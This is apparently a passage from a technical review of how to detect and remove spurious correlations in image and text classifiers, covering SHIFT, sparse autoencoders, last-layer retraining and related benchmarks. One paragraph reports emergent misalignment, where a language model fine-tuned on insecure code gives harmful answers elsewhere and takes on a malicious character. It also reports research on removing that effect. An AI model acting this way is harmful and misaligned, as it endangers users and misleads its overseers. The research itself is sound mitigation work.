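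Models that answer questions about images have similar problems. A SpuriVerse image might show someone holding an umbrella in bright sunshine, and a model asked about the weather answers that it is raining. If an engineer used that model to label images by weather, it would mislabel exactly the images that break the link between umbrellas and rain.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on SpuriVerse. The best scored 82.0% on ordinary questions but 51.5% on generated images with a spurious feature, where guessing would score 40.7%. The gap exaggerates the usual effect of spurious features, because the researchers selected cases that had misled at least one of the models tested. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do considerably better.

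Prompting GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features before answering raised its accuracy on the original photographs from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning a smaller model on the generated images raised its accuracy on photographs with unfamiliar spurious features from 35.2% to 78.4%, but lowered its general performance by 14 points.

Some features are also hard to put into words. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the feature's name and works only if CLIP can recognise the feature from a text description. Le and colleagues cite frequency patterns (how rapidly brightness changes across an image), which a network can use but people can't see. A program could measure such a pattern, but someone would first have to suspect it was there.

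### The human checks that remain

People still have to review the proposed features. At 45 seconds each, the pace of the Salient ImageNet workers, reviewing GPT-4o's 1,717 proposals would take about 21 hours. Checking 20 generated images for each of the 194 accepted cases would take another 49 hours. The total of 70 hours is about 34 minutes for each of the 124 features in SpuriVerse, or $4.50 at $8 an hour, close to the $4 per spurious feature that Salient ImageNet paid its workers. Using a model to propose features may therefore widen the search without lowering the cost per confirmed feature.

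The machine's labels also need checking, separately for each class and each value of the feature. With two classes and ten yes-or-no features, there are 40 combinations. Checking 100 images from each would require 4,000 marks. If 85% of the labels were right, the accuracy estimate for each combination would have a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. At $0.004 per mark, the check would cost $16 with one crowd worker per image. If the features need a radiologist, the check would take 50 hours at 45 seconds per scan.

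These checks could miss errors that occur only when several features are unusual at once. Checking all 2,048 groups would bring back the original problem, but checking every pair of features is feasible. If each feature is unusual in 5% of cases, independently of the others, 40,000 images per class should include about 100 examples of any given pair of unusual features. The vision-language model can search for these examples, leaving people to confirm about 9,000 cases: 100 for each of the 45 pairs in each of the two classes. People would also need to check a sample of the images the model did not select, to see whether it had missed any examples.

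## Editing features by hand when no counterexamples exist

Rebalancing needs at least a few examples in which the spurious feature and the label disagree. Suppose every man in a set of biographies is a professor and every woman is a nurse. A classifier that uses only gender and one that uses only profession make the same predictions on every biography, so neither reweighting nor a validation score can favour the right one. In the $n/p$ rule, $p$ is zero, so labelling more of the same data will never help. DFR recovered much of the core feature from networks trained without counterexamples, but only because the held-out data contained some.

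In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) describe two ways a dataset can lack counterexamples. Each class may come from a different source, as when all the scans of one disease come from a single hospital. Or people may train a language model on their own ratings, using only tasks they can easily check, so the raters approve an answer exactly when it is good. An engineer who can't collect counterexamples can ask a person to judge the network's features instead of its data.

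### Sparse last layers

The crowd workers for Salient ImageNet judged five features per class, although the last layer of a ResNet-50 uses all 2,048. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, instead refit the last layer so that each class really does depend on only a few features. They keep the feature extractor frozen and add a penalty called the elastic net:

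$$\min_{W,b}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(Wz_i+b,\,y_i)+\lambda\Big[\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert W\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert W\rVert_1\Big]$$

The symbols mean the same as for DFR, except that α divides the penalty between squared weights (L2) and absolute weights (L1). As in DFR, the L1 part leaves many features unused. Wong and colleagues fit the layer at many values of λ and keep the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy is within 5% of the best. On ImageNet this leaves 20 to 30 features per class. Fitting takes hours on one graphics processor and needs no group labels.

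The table shows how much accuracy remains when each layer is limited to its highest-weighted features, ten per class for ImageNet and five for the two text tasks.

| Task | Dense layer, all features | Dense layer, top features | Sparse layer, all features | Sparse layer, top features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 74.0% | 58.5% | 72.2% | 69.8% |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 | 61.2% | 29.0% | 60.0% | 45.8% |
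| Film review sentiment | 91.5% | 53.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Toxic comments | 83.3% | 55.4% | 82.5% | 82.3% |

Inspecting the top five features of the dense sentiment classifier reveals almost nothing about how it works, because those features alone predict sentiment little better than guessing.

To test whether people understand a sparse layer better, Wong and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw five randomly chosen features that the layer used for some class, with their weights, but not the name of the class. The worker then guessed which of three photographs the network would give the highest probability of belonging to that class. Over 1,000 tasks, the workers were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Part of this difference comes from the test's design, because five features are about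 a fifth of what the sparse layer uses for a class and a tiny fraction of what the dense layer uses. But having fewer features is also the practical reason to use a sparse layer, since nobody can inspect 2,048 features per class.

In a second study, workers looked for spurious features. They saw images from two classes that strongly activated the same feature, described any pattern the images shared, and said for each class whether the pattern belonged to the object or its surroundings. Using two classes helps isolate the pattern, because images from a single class have many things in common. Workers found a shared pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer. One such pattern was a chain-link fence, which the network used as evidence for "ballplayer". Adding a fence to other photographs could make it predict that class.

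An engineer can remove such a feature by setting its weight to zero. Wong and colleagues mostly diagnosed classifiers instead of repairing them, but they also tried switching features off for single images. They could correct over 30% of the sparse layer's mistakes on ImageNet by setting one feature to zero, chosen separately for each mistake. Because the choice changed with each mistake, the result doesn't show how well removing a feature permanently would work.

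Without labelling comments by identity, they also found a problem in a toxicity classifier that other researchers had already tried to fix. The original classifier had treated mentions of religions and other identities as signs of toxicity. The repaired one, once given a sparse last layer, used them as evidence that a comment was harmless. Identity words made up 43% of the words shown for its "non-toxic" features, and adding "christianity" to toxic comments changed the prediction to non-toxic in 74.4% of cases. With the repaired classifier's own dense layer, the same edit still changed the prediction for 62.2% of those comments.

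A sparse last layer still uses the network's original features, so they remain hard to interpret. Like Singla and Feizi, Wong and colleagues rely mainly on robust networks for their pictures of features.

### SHIFT on professional biographies

SHIFT, the method that Marks and colleagues propose, uses sparse autoencoders to split a network's activity into finer features before anyone judges them. An autoencoder writes the activity $x$ at one point in the network as

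$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\varepsilon(x)$$

where each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input, $b$ is a constant and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Its training keeps ε small and most of the $f_i$ at zero. For Pythia-70M, a small language model, Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders with 64 times as many features as $x$ has entries.

Their test uses Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The training set contains only male professors and female nurses. The test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The procedure is as follows:

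1. Fit a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's internal activity to tell professors from nurses in the training set.
2. Estimate how much each autoencoder feature contributes to the classifier's output, and keep the features with a large effect. This left 67.
3. Have a person inspect each one. The person sees passages of general web and book text that activate the feature most, and the words whose predicted probability changes most when the feature is off. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including features that promote words associated with women.
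4. Set those 55 features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
5. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same training set with the features still off.

Switching off every feature in turn would take too long, so the second step uses a linear approximation. If $m$ is the negative log-probability of the correct profession, the estimated effect of switching off feature $i$ is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_i=-f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

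A large positive effect means the classifier would do worse without the feature. To estimate the effect more accurately, Marks and colleagues compute the gradient at ten points between the feature's current value and zero. They add the effects over all the words in each biography, then average these totals over biographies.

The next table gives the results on the balanced test set. Gender accuracy is the share of cases in which the classifier predicts "professor" for a man or "nurse" for a woman, so 50% is ideal. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, profession accuracy $P$ and gender accuracy $G$. Because the four groups are equal in size, accuracy is $P+G-0.5$ on male professors and female nurses, and $P-G+0.5$ on female professors and male nurses.

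| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Usual link holds | Usual link broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 92.8% | 84.2% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 98.7% | 52.3% |
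| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

When gender and profession conflicted, the original classifier followed gender about three-quarters of the time. Editing its features based on human judgement removed most of its reliance on gender, and retraining brought it close to a classifier trained on balanced data.

The fourth row is the fairest check on the human judgements. Marks and colleagues used gender labels on the balanced set to find the 55 features that mattered most for predicting gender. Switching those off gave the same profession accuracy as switching off the 55 that people had chosen. The published worst-group score is 13 points higher for the human choice, but this advantage is doubtful because the fourth row's worst-group score, 62.9%, is inconsistent with the other figures in that row. With four equal groups, those figures imply that no group could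 score below 68.4%.

The autoencoder was essential, because Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of Pythia-70M's individual neurons and gave up trying to judge them. Using gender labels to choose neurons did much worse than SHIFT. Another method that needs no counterexamples compares each biography with a list of named concepts and classifies it from the similarities. It reached 83.3% accuracy on profession and 67.7% on the worst group.

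Judging 67 features would take about 50 minutes at the Salient ImageNet workers' pace of 45 seconds per feature, though reading passages of text is probably slower. This is far less work than labelling a large dataset, and the labels wouldn't have helped here anyway. But the judges were the researchers, who had built the task around gender and knew what to look for. Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works without knowing the unwanted signal in advance, but this experiment doesn't really test that.

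### A language model as the judge

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders and replaced the person with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. For each feature, the model received the five passages that most activated the feature and the five words the feature most promoted, then rated the feature's relation to each concept, such as "gender" or "nurse", from 0 to 4.

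The researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the model's instructions where its scores differed from their labels. After the adjustments, agreement (kappa) was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Agreement may be lower on new examples if they measured it on the same 60. The model often gave a 0 to features that were related to the concept, so they counted any score of 1 or more as related. Newer models may score features more accurately.

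The test scores an autoencoder by how much of the possible improvement it delivers:

$$S=\frac{A_{\text{edited}}-A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}}-A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where the three terms are the accuracies of the edited classifier, the biased one and one trained directly on the intended label. By this measure, the original SHIFT experiment scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 before retraining.

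Across autoencoders, scores with and without the language model's filter correlated at 0.81, so the filter is largely unnecessary for ranking autoencoders. The correlation is much weaker evidence about whether the model judges individual features correctly, because an autoencoder that separates gender from profession well could score highly whether or not the filter is used to choose features.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of tests for autoencoders, then dropped the judge to avoid its cost and possible biases. It trains a separate linear classifier to predict the spurious signal, such as gender, and switches off the features that contribute most to that prediction. This is fast, but choosing features with labels requires the counterexamples that SHIFT was meant to do without. If all the labelled men were professors and all the labelled women nurses,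 a classifier trained to predict gender would learn profession as well.

The CLIP method in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) has the same problem. It switches off features whose average activation on images with the spurious feature exceeds their average on images without it by some threshold. If the spurious feature always matches the class, this comparison would also pick out features of the object itself.

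### Larger models and harder tasks

In their 2024 study, Karvonen and colleagues repeated the biography task with Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. The classifiers trained on its activity relied mainly on profession, even though gender predicted the training labels just as well. The researchers therefore reversed the task and removed profession to improve accuracy on gender. The table shows the best result from any autoencoder.

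| Model | Professions | Profession accuracy: before | After | Gender accuracy: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | professor, nurse | 72% | 91% | 77% | 52% |
| Pythia-70M | architect, journalist | 63% | 88% | 86% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-2B | professor, nurse | 86% | 65% | 64% | 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B | architect, journalist | 80% | 55% | 69% | 94% |

The autoencoders could evidently separate the two signals in the larger model. But removing profession to reveal gender is the opposite of what a practitioner wants, and these results don't show that a person could have found the gender features. The results also depend on how the classifier was trained. With large training batches, the Gemma-2-2B classifier hardly used gender, and its accuracy on gender was below 55%.

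SAEBench covers more than 200 autoencoders, on models with up to nine billion parameters. In most designs, wider autoencoders were worse at removing spurious signals when the same number of features was switched off. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a wider autoencoder divides one broad feature into many narrow ones. If so, a person would have to find and judge more features to remove a signal such as gender. The exception was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow features together and generally improved with width.

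These comparisons may not mean much, however. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked the removal score on artificial data whose true features were known. A perfect autoencoder, built from those features, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Better autoencoders tended to score higher when the test switched off ten features (rank correlation 0.65), but lower when it switched off 100 (−0.15) or 500 (−0.64). Chanin recommends against using the score, though *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) still uses it.

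The audit concerns how well the score ranks autoencoders, so it doesn't undermine the accuracies in the original SHIFT experiment, which were measured directly on a balanced test set. But much of the evidence on larger models relies on that score, so the audit leaves that evidence thin. Chanin also cites several studies in which simpler supervised methods beat sparse autoencoders, including on classification with scarce or noisy labels.

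Removing a spurious signal from an image classifier may require finding and switching off most of the features that carry it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested eight features that respond to image regions an aircraft classifier uses. Switching off one feature across the whole image lowered the score of the correct class by only 0.098 on average. Switching it off only where it was most active lowered the score by 0.007. Blurring the image region had a much larger effect, so the classifier probably represents the same evidence in several features.

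*LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) applies a related idea to skin lesions and knee X-rays. People write one description for each class instead of a label for each image, and a vision-language model uses the descriptions to decide which parts of an image are core. On both datasets, this improved worst-group accuracy without lowering overall accuracy. Whoever writes the descriptions still has to know what the disease looks like.

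### Activity that the autoencoder misses

A person can judge only the features that the autoencoder finds. In the Pythia-70M experiment, the leftover term ε accounted for 1–15% of the variation in the model's activity. SHIFT leaves that part in place, so the classifier can still use any gender information in it.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tested a severe case by keeping only 4,096 of the 32,768 features in each autoencoder. They also made specialised autoencoders by training the general ones further on text similar to the task's. Using only five biographies, they retrieved eight million words and word fragments of such text from a large public collection.

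| Autoencoder | Gender accuracy | Worst group | Gender accuracy after retraining | Worst group after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, full size | 54.0% | 76.0% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised, full size | 53.4% | 88.5% | 51.9% | 89.5% |
| General, one-eighth size | 68.2% | 48.6% | 68.8% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, one-eighth size | 52.2% | 78.8% | 52.1% | 88.5% |

With most of the features missing, the classifier still relied on gender, and retraining didn't help. Retraining uses the same male professors and female nurses, so nothing discourages the classifier from using whatever gender information remains. Retraining helps only after the edit has removed nearly all of the spurious signal.

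Specialised training repaired most of the damage in the small autoencoders, but its benefit at full size is less certain. Muhamed and colleagues used gender labels to choose features and picked the number to switch off by accuracy on balanced validation data. Their figures for the general autoencoder are identical to those of Marks and colleagues, who had people choose the features. The 12.5-point improvement may therefore come partly from the different method of choosing features. Most of the improvement disappears after retraining anyway.

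### Features with misleading descriptions

A feature that is easy to name can also behave differently from its name. Karvonen and colleagues describe features that respond to 95% of words starting with "S" but ignore an arbitrary 5%, because narrower features respond to those words instead. The autoencoder's training causes this by rewarding the use of as few features as possible. If a feature for "pig" is active, also activating one for "mammal" is redundant, so the "mammal" feature may come to respond only to mammals other than pigs.

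As in Salient ImageNet, the strongest examples don't show such exceptions. In the biography task, a person could switch off a feature for female words while a narrower one, perhaps for a particular first name, still revealed gender. If the narrower feature has little effect on the training set, the person may not even inspect it.

The opposite mistake removes useful evidence. The automated version of SHIFT switches off features that the language model labels as unrelated to profession. Because the language model tends to miss real connections, this could make the classifier worse at its intended task.

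Without counterexamples, it's hard to detect either kind of mistake. In the original experiment, the correct edit lowered accuracy on male professors and female nurses from 99.3% to 92.5%. An engineer with data on only those two groups would have seen this drop but not the 60-point improvement on the other groups. Removing a core feature by mistake could produce a similar drop.

### Spurious signals that nobody recognises

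Most people know that gender shouldn't determine whether someone is a professor, but other spurious signals are harder to recognize. If the biographies of professors and nurses came from different websites, a feature might track one site's formal writing style, and a judge could easily mistake that style for a sign of academic work.

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) try to find such signals without anyone naming them. Their main example is emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained further on insecure code starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They argue that every training example contains both the coding task and the character of someone hiding malicious intent, so the model learns both. The effect surprised the researchers who discovered it, so nobody would have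 known to look for it beforehand.

The method first trains the model in the ordinary way and records the change ΔW in each weight matrix. It finds the strongest single direction in that change, given by an output vector $u$ and an input vector $v$. It then starts again from the original model and removes this direction from every gradient $g$ during training:

$$g\leftarrow g-\langle g,\,uv^\top\rangle\,uv^\top$$

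This prevents the model from learning to rely more on that direction, but keeps whatever it had already stored there. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues consider this better than switching a concept off, because the concept may have legitimate uses.

In a 32-billion-parameter model, the method removed all the measured misalignment caused by training on insecure code and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment to about a fifth. When the training data was financial advice from right-leaning forum users, it more than halved the model's political drift on other topics.

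The guarantee behind the method depends on the spurious signal being stronger and simpler than the task. If the spurious part of the average gradient has size $s$, and the task part has size $t$ and consists of $r$ equally strong subskills, then the match between the direction found and the true one is at least

$$1-\frac{2t}{s\sqrt r}$$

apart from an error that shrinks as the dataset grows. A value of 1 is a perfect match. If the spurious part is five times as large as the task part and there are 16 subskills, the match is at least 0.9. With only one subskill, the bound falls to 0.6. Telling professors from nurses may be closer to that second case, so the strongest direction could easily mix gender with profession.

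Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that engineers inspect the directions and use their domain knowledge to decide which ones to remove. This again relies on someone recognising the signal as spurious.

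## When the fix fails or cannot be applied

Last-layer retraining can fail even after people have supplied thousands of group labels for a balanced set. The network may not have learned the core feature, the data may contain no counterexamples, or the groups may leave out the feature that matters. Some models also have no last layer that a balanced set could correct. An engineer can check for most of these problems with a small pilot set.

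### Has the network learned the core feature?

The decoding test measures how well a linear classifier can recover the core feature from the frozen network:

1. Collect a few dozen held-out examples from every group and run them through the feature extractor.
2. Fit a linear classifier on half of them, with equal numbers from each group, to predict the class.
3. Measure worst-group accuracy on the other half.
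4. Repeat with the features of a network that had no chance to learn the core feature from this data, such as the pretrained network before any further training.

The pilot uses the same calculation as DFR, so it roughly previews the final result. With 50 test examples in a group and 80% accuracy, the standard error is 5.7 points. A low score alone is ambiguous because a small pilot set also leads to a poor fit. If the trained network does no better than the comparison network on the same examples, that is a clearer sign of failure.

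The groups must be balanced. *FiLoRA* (2026) found that spurious features alone still separated the classes, so high accuracy on unbalanced data is weak evidence about the core feature. Checking whether the network still represents the spurious feature is also no use. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) points out that retraining the last layer changes only how much each feature counts. A linear classifier could therefore still recover the background after a successful fix.

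The table lists four cases in which the core feature was partly or wholly missing. The last row gives average accuracy, and the others give worst-group accuracy.

| Training data | Refitted last layer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and trucks, each below a digit that always matches | about 61% | 61.4% for a network trained only on the digits |
| Digits in a colour that always matches | 77.3% | 94.5% for training without the colour link |
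| Waterbirds, without pretraining | 53.9% | 92.9% with ImageNet pretraining |
| Cars, trucks, cats and dogs, with a digit that halves the options | 68.1% | 87.8% for a network trained on the photographs alone |

The first row comes from Dominoes, the dataset Kirichenko and colleagues used, in which each image stacks a digit and a vehicle. Training on these images hardly helped the network recognise the vehicles, because the digit was simpler and always matched the label. On Waterbirds, average accuracy before refitting was 88.0% even though worst-group accuracy was only 6.9%.

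The last row is from Du (2023), *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*. One digit always appeared with cars and cats, the other with trucks and dogs. The digit therefore distinguished cats from dogs but not cats from cars. The network learned to separate animals from vehicles with 96.8% accuracy, but it classified 99% of dogs shown with the cats' digit as cats. Refitting recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. A decoding test on broad categories would have missed the problem, so the test should use the same classes as the task.

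Wrong class labels can also stop a network from learning the core feature. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse a two-layer linear network with unlimited data. The label equals a core signal plus noise with standard deviation $\eta_c$, and the spurious feature equals the label plus noise with standard deviation $\eta_s$. The lowest training loss gives the core feature a share of the weight equal to

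$$\alpha=\frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2+\eta_s^2}$$

If the core noise is half the spurious noise, the share is 80%. If it is twice the spurious noise, the share is 20%. The new last layer then has to scale the features up to recover the core signal, which also amplifies the noise from the spurious feature. Ye and colleagues prove that when the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the error after refitting is, with enough training, at most $1+\eta_c^2/\eta_s^2$ times the minimum. When the core noise is much larger, the error can be many times the minimum.

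They tested this on Waterbirds by making some class labels wrong. The table shows worst-group accuracy after refitting, measured against the correct labels.

| Wrong class labels | Ordinary training | ImageNet features, no further training | A quarter of the features frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| 2% | 93.6% | 92.9% | 93.6% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 93.0% | 92.8% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 93.1% | 92.4% |

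The background matches the recorded label in 95% of the Waterbirds training images. Once 6% of the labels are wrong, the background predicts the recorded label better than the bird does, and training on Waterbirds makes the features worse than the ImageNet features the network started with. The data used to refit the last layer also had wrong labels, but this can't explain the drop, because the ImageNet features without training on Waterbirds performed almost as well as before.

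Ye and colleagues propose the remedy shown in the last column. They take some principal components of the pretrained network's features, which requires no labels, and freeze them while the rest train as usual. Methods that emphasise a network's mistakes did worse than ordinary training. With 10% wrong labels, refitting after Just Train Twice gave 78.6%.

An engineer can have a second person relabel the classes in a sample of the data before anyone labels groups. If the class labels are wrong more often than the spurious feature disagrees with them, the model's learned features are probably poor.

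### Features that mix core and spurious information

A network can pass the decoding test and still respond to the spurious feature after refitting. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. In the training set, 46% of the benign lesions had a coloured patch on the skin nearby, but none of the malignant ones did. To create the missing group, they pasted patches onto malignant images, 60 for validation and 479 for testing.

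| Group | Ordinary training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but they define the worst group as the one that was worst before refitting. After refitting, benign lesions without a patch became the worst group, so worst-group accuracy by the usual definition rose only to 77.7%.

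These accuracies don't clearly show that the network relied on the patches. If it used patches as evidence of a benign lesion, pasting one onto a malignant image should have lowered its accuracy, but the original network was equally accurate with and without a patch. After refitting, its accuracy was 13 points higher with a patch. The pasted patches may look different from real ones, in which case the new layer could have learned to use them as evidence of cancer.

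Heatmaps of single internal features are more direct evidence. Some features tracked only the lesion, and others only the patch or the surrounding skin. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. DFR set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero but kept some of these mixed features. Le and colleagues caution that the heatmaps may be inaccurate and the result may not hold for other datasets. They suggest that either logistic regression is too crude to pick out the purely core features, or ordinary training doesn't learn the core features well enough.

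Later work has tried to improve the features that reach the last layer. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trace the mixing to average pooling. A network such as ResNet computes each feature as a grid of values, one for each region of the image, then averages the grid into a single number. If a feature responds to the lesion in one region and the patch in another, the average blends the two responses, and no weight in the last layer can separate them.

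Chew and Wang measure how far the output depends on the core part of the image by replacing one part at a time:

$$\mathrm{CEP}=100\%\times\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{E_{\text{core}}(x)}{E_{\text{core}}(x)+E_{\text{spurious}}(x)}\right]$$

Here $E_{\text{core}}$ is the change in the output when the core part comes from another image and the spurious part stays the same, and $E_{\text{spurious}}$ is the reverse. On Dominoes, the score was 69.9% after ordinary training and 81.6% after DFR. Retraining the last convolutional layer as well raised it only to 85.7%. The paper's method replaces the plain average with an image-dependent weighted average, and trains the weighting and the last layer together on the balanced set. It scored 95.2%, about the same as a network trained on data without the spurious link.

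Accuracy improved much less. On six datasets, the method beat DFR by 1.2 to 4.0 points on minority examples. It gave no real benefit on coloured digits, where the core and spurious features occupy the same pixels. Training the feature extractor with a loss designed to produce better features improved both methods.

Not every network mixes its features this way. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found signs that core and spurious features can already be separate in the last layer, in which case refitting that layer is enough.

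Another possibility is that core information exists in earlier layers but is lost before the last one. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore fitted the classifier on features selected from every layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA and from 67.3% to 69.7% on a skin lesion dataset, but fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. The gain on skin lesions is about as large as the variation between runs. Most of the selected features came from late layers, so this kind of loss is probably not the main problem.

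*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trains a network's intermediate layers on skin images and chest X-rays with guidance from a specialist "teacher" network. The tests include training sets in which the spurious cue always appears with the class. But the teacher can learn spurious cues too, so the researchers advise first removing the most easily identified ones from its training data, which still requires someone to find them.

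### Are there counterexamples to label?

DFR needs counterexamples in the reweighting set, but often not in the data used to train the feature extractor. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained the extractor without the minority groups and then used those groups to refit the last layer, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA.

A small sample can show whether enough counterexamples exist. If people check 300 random examples of a class and find none, counterexamples probably make up less than 1% of it. At 1%, finding 50 counterexamples would take about 5,000 labels.

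Collecting new examples is the most reliable solution. For the collapsed lung, an engineer could look for scans taken before doctors inserted the chest drain, which show the patients who most need a diagnosis. A specialist must diagnose each new scan, and the new source can introduce its own spurious feature. If every scan of an untreated lung comes from one hospital, the last layer can learn to recognise that hospital. The engineer should therefore collect examples of every group from the new source, not just the missing one.

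Making synthetic counterexamples is cheaper, but the pasted patches suggest that a network can learn to use the alteration itself as a cue. Synthetic counterexamples also reduce reliance only on the features they alter. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted an ImageNet network on objects with random backgrounds, accuracy rose only slightly on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, because backgrounds are not the main difference between those images and photographs.

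Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train several classifiers that explain the training data in different ways, then choose among them. Suppose that all the labelled cows stand on grass and all the labelled camels on sand. One classifier might use the animal and another the background, and both would be right on every labelled image. The classifiers share a feature extractor but have separate last layers, and training minimises

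$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

The first term is each classifier's loss on the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between the classifiers' predictions on unlabelled images from the setting where the engineer will use the model. It is zero when the predictions are independent. The third term stops a classifier from predicting the same class for nearly every unlabelled image.

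People then assign class labels to the images on which the classifiers disagree most, and the engineer keeps the classifier that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels. In tests where the spurious feature always matched the class, their method did better with 4 labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. A person can also choose by looking at heatmaps for each classifier, which needs no labels from the new setting. However, in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, heatmaps did not help people notice a cue they hadn't been told about.

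The unlabelled images must still contain counterexamples. If the classes are equally common and the background matches the animal in a share $m$ of the unlabelled images, the mutual information between a perfect animal classifier and a perfect background classifier is

$$I=1+m\log_2 m+(1-m)\log_2(1-m)$$

This value is 0 bits when half the backgrounds match, 0.71 when 95% match and 1 when all match. Training pushes it towards zero, so at 95% training penalises the pair of classifiers the engineer wants. Those two classifiers disagree on only 5% of the images, whereas two independent classifiers would disagree on half.

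This fits the findings of *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), which compared this method with D-BAT, a related method that rewards disagreement directly. How well each method worked depended heavily on how often the spurious link held in the unlabelled data, and neither was best in every case. Training diverse classifiers therefore saves people from searching for counterexamples by hand, but it doesn't remove the need for counterexamples.

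*Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) trains models biased towards different features, such as shape or texture, and has them learn from each other's predictions on unlabelled data. This can steer them away from a spurious feature. If there is no source of counterexamples, the engineer can still have people judge the network's features, as in SHIFT.

### Is the spurious feature known, and will it stay the same?

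Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that someone has defined. If accuracy on a group is $A$, then accuracy on a subgroup that makes up a share $q$ of it could be as low as

$$\max\left\{0,\;1-\frac{1-A}{q}\right\}$$

A classifier with 90% accuracy on a group could have 50% accuracy on a subgroup that makes up a fifth of it, or 0% on one that makes up a tenth. DFR's worst-group accuracy of 88.3% on CelebA therefore doesn't rule out that the classifier gets every member of some smaller subgroup wrong.

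In CelebA, hair length could define such a subgroup. *DDB* (2025), which proposes balancing data with a diffusion model, notes that most blond people in the dataset are women with long hair. Balancing by gender removes the part of the link between long and blond hair that comes from gender. But if blond women also have longer hair than other women, the rest of the link remains, and the network may still do badly on blond women with short hair. On UrbanCars, correcting for one known spurious feature made networks rely more on the other.

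The failure could be harder to notice in a medical case. Le and colleagues cite a melanoma classifier with nearly 100% accuracy that was sensitive to surgical markings, which are common on suspicious lesions. If an engineer balanced skin images by coloured patches, the worst-group score would not show that the classifier relied on the markings.

The easiest check is to compute accuracy for every attribute that already has labels, including those nobody suspects. CelebA, for example, labels 38 attributes besides hair colour and gender. Some small groups will score poorly by chance, so the engineer should confirm a poor score on new examples. Holstege and colleagues warn that reducing reliance on one spurious feature could have unintended effects on other subgroups, and they recommend testing the model in the setting where people will use it.

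An engineer who knows more about the core feature than the spurious one can use that knowledge instead. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) starts from a broader category that contains all the classes, such as "bird" for waterbirds and landbirds. It uses CLIP to help discard features unrelated to birds and encourages the network to use as many bird-related features as possible. The method needs no group labels and could remove backgrounds that nobody has listed. It would be less useful for classifying hair colour when gender is the spurious feature, because gender is related to the broader category "person".

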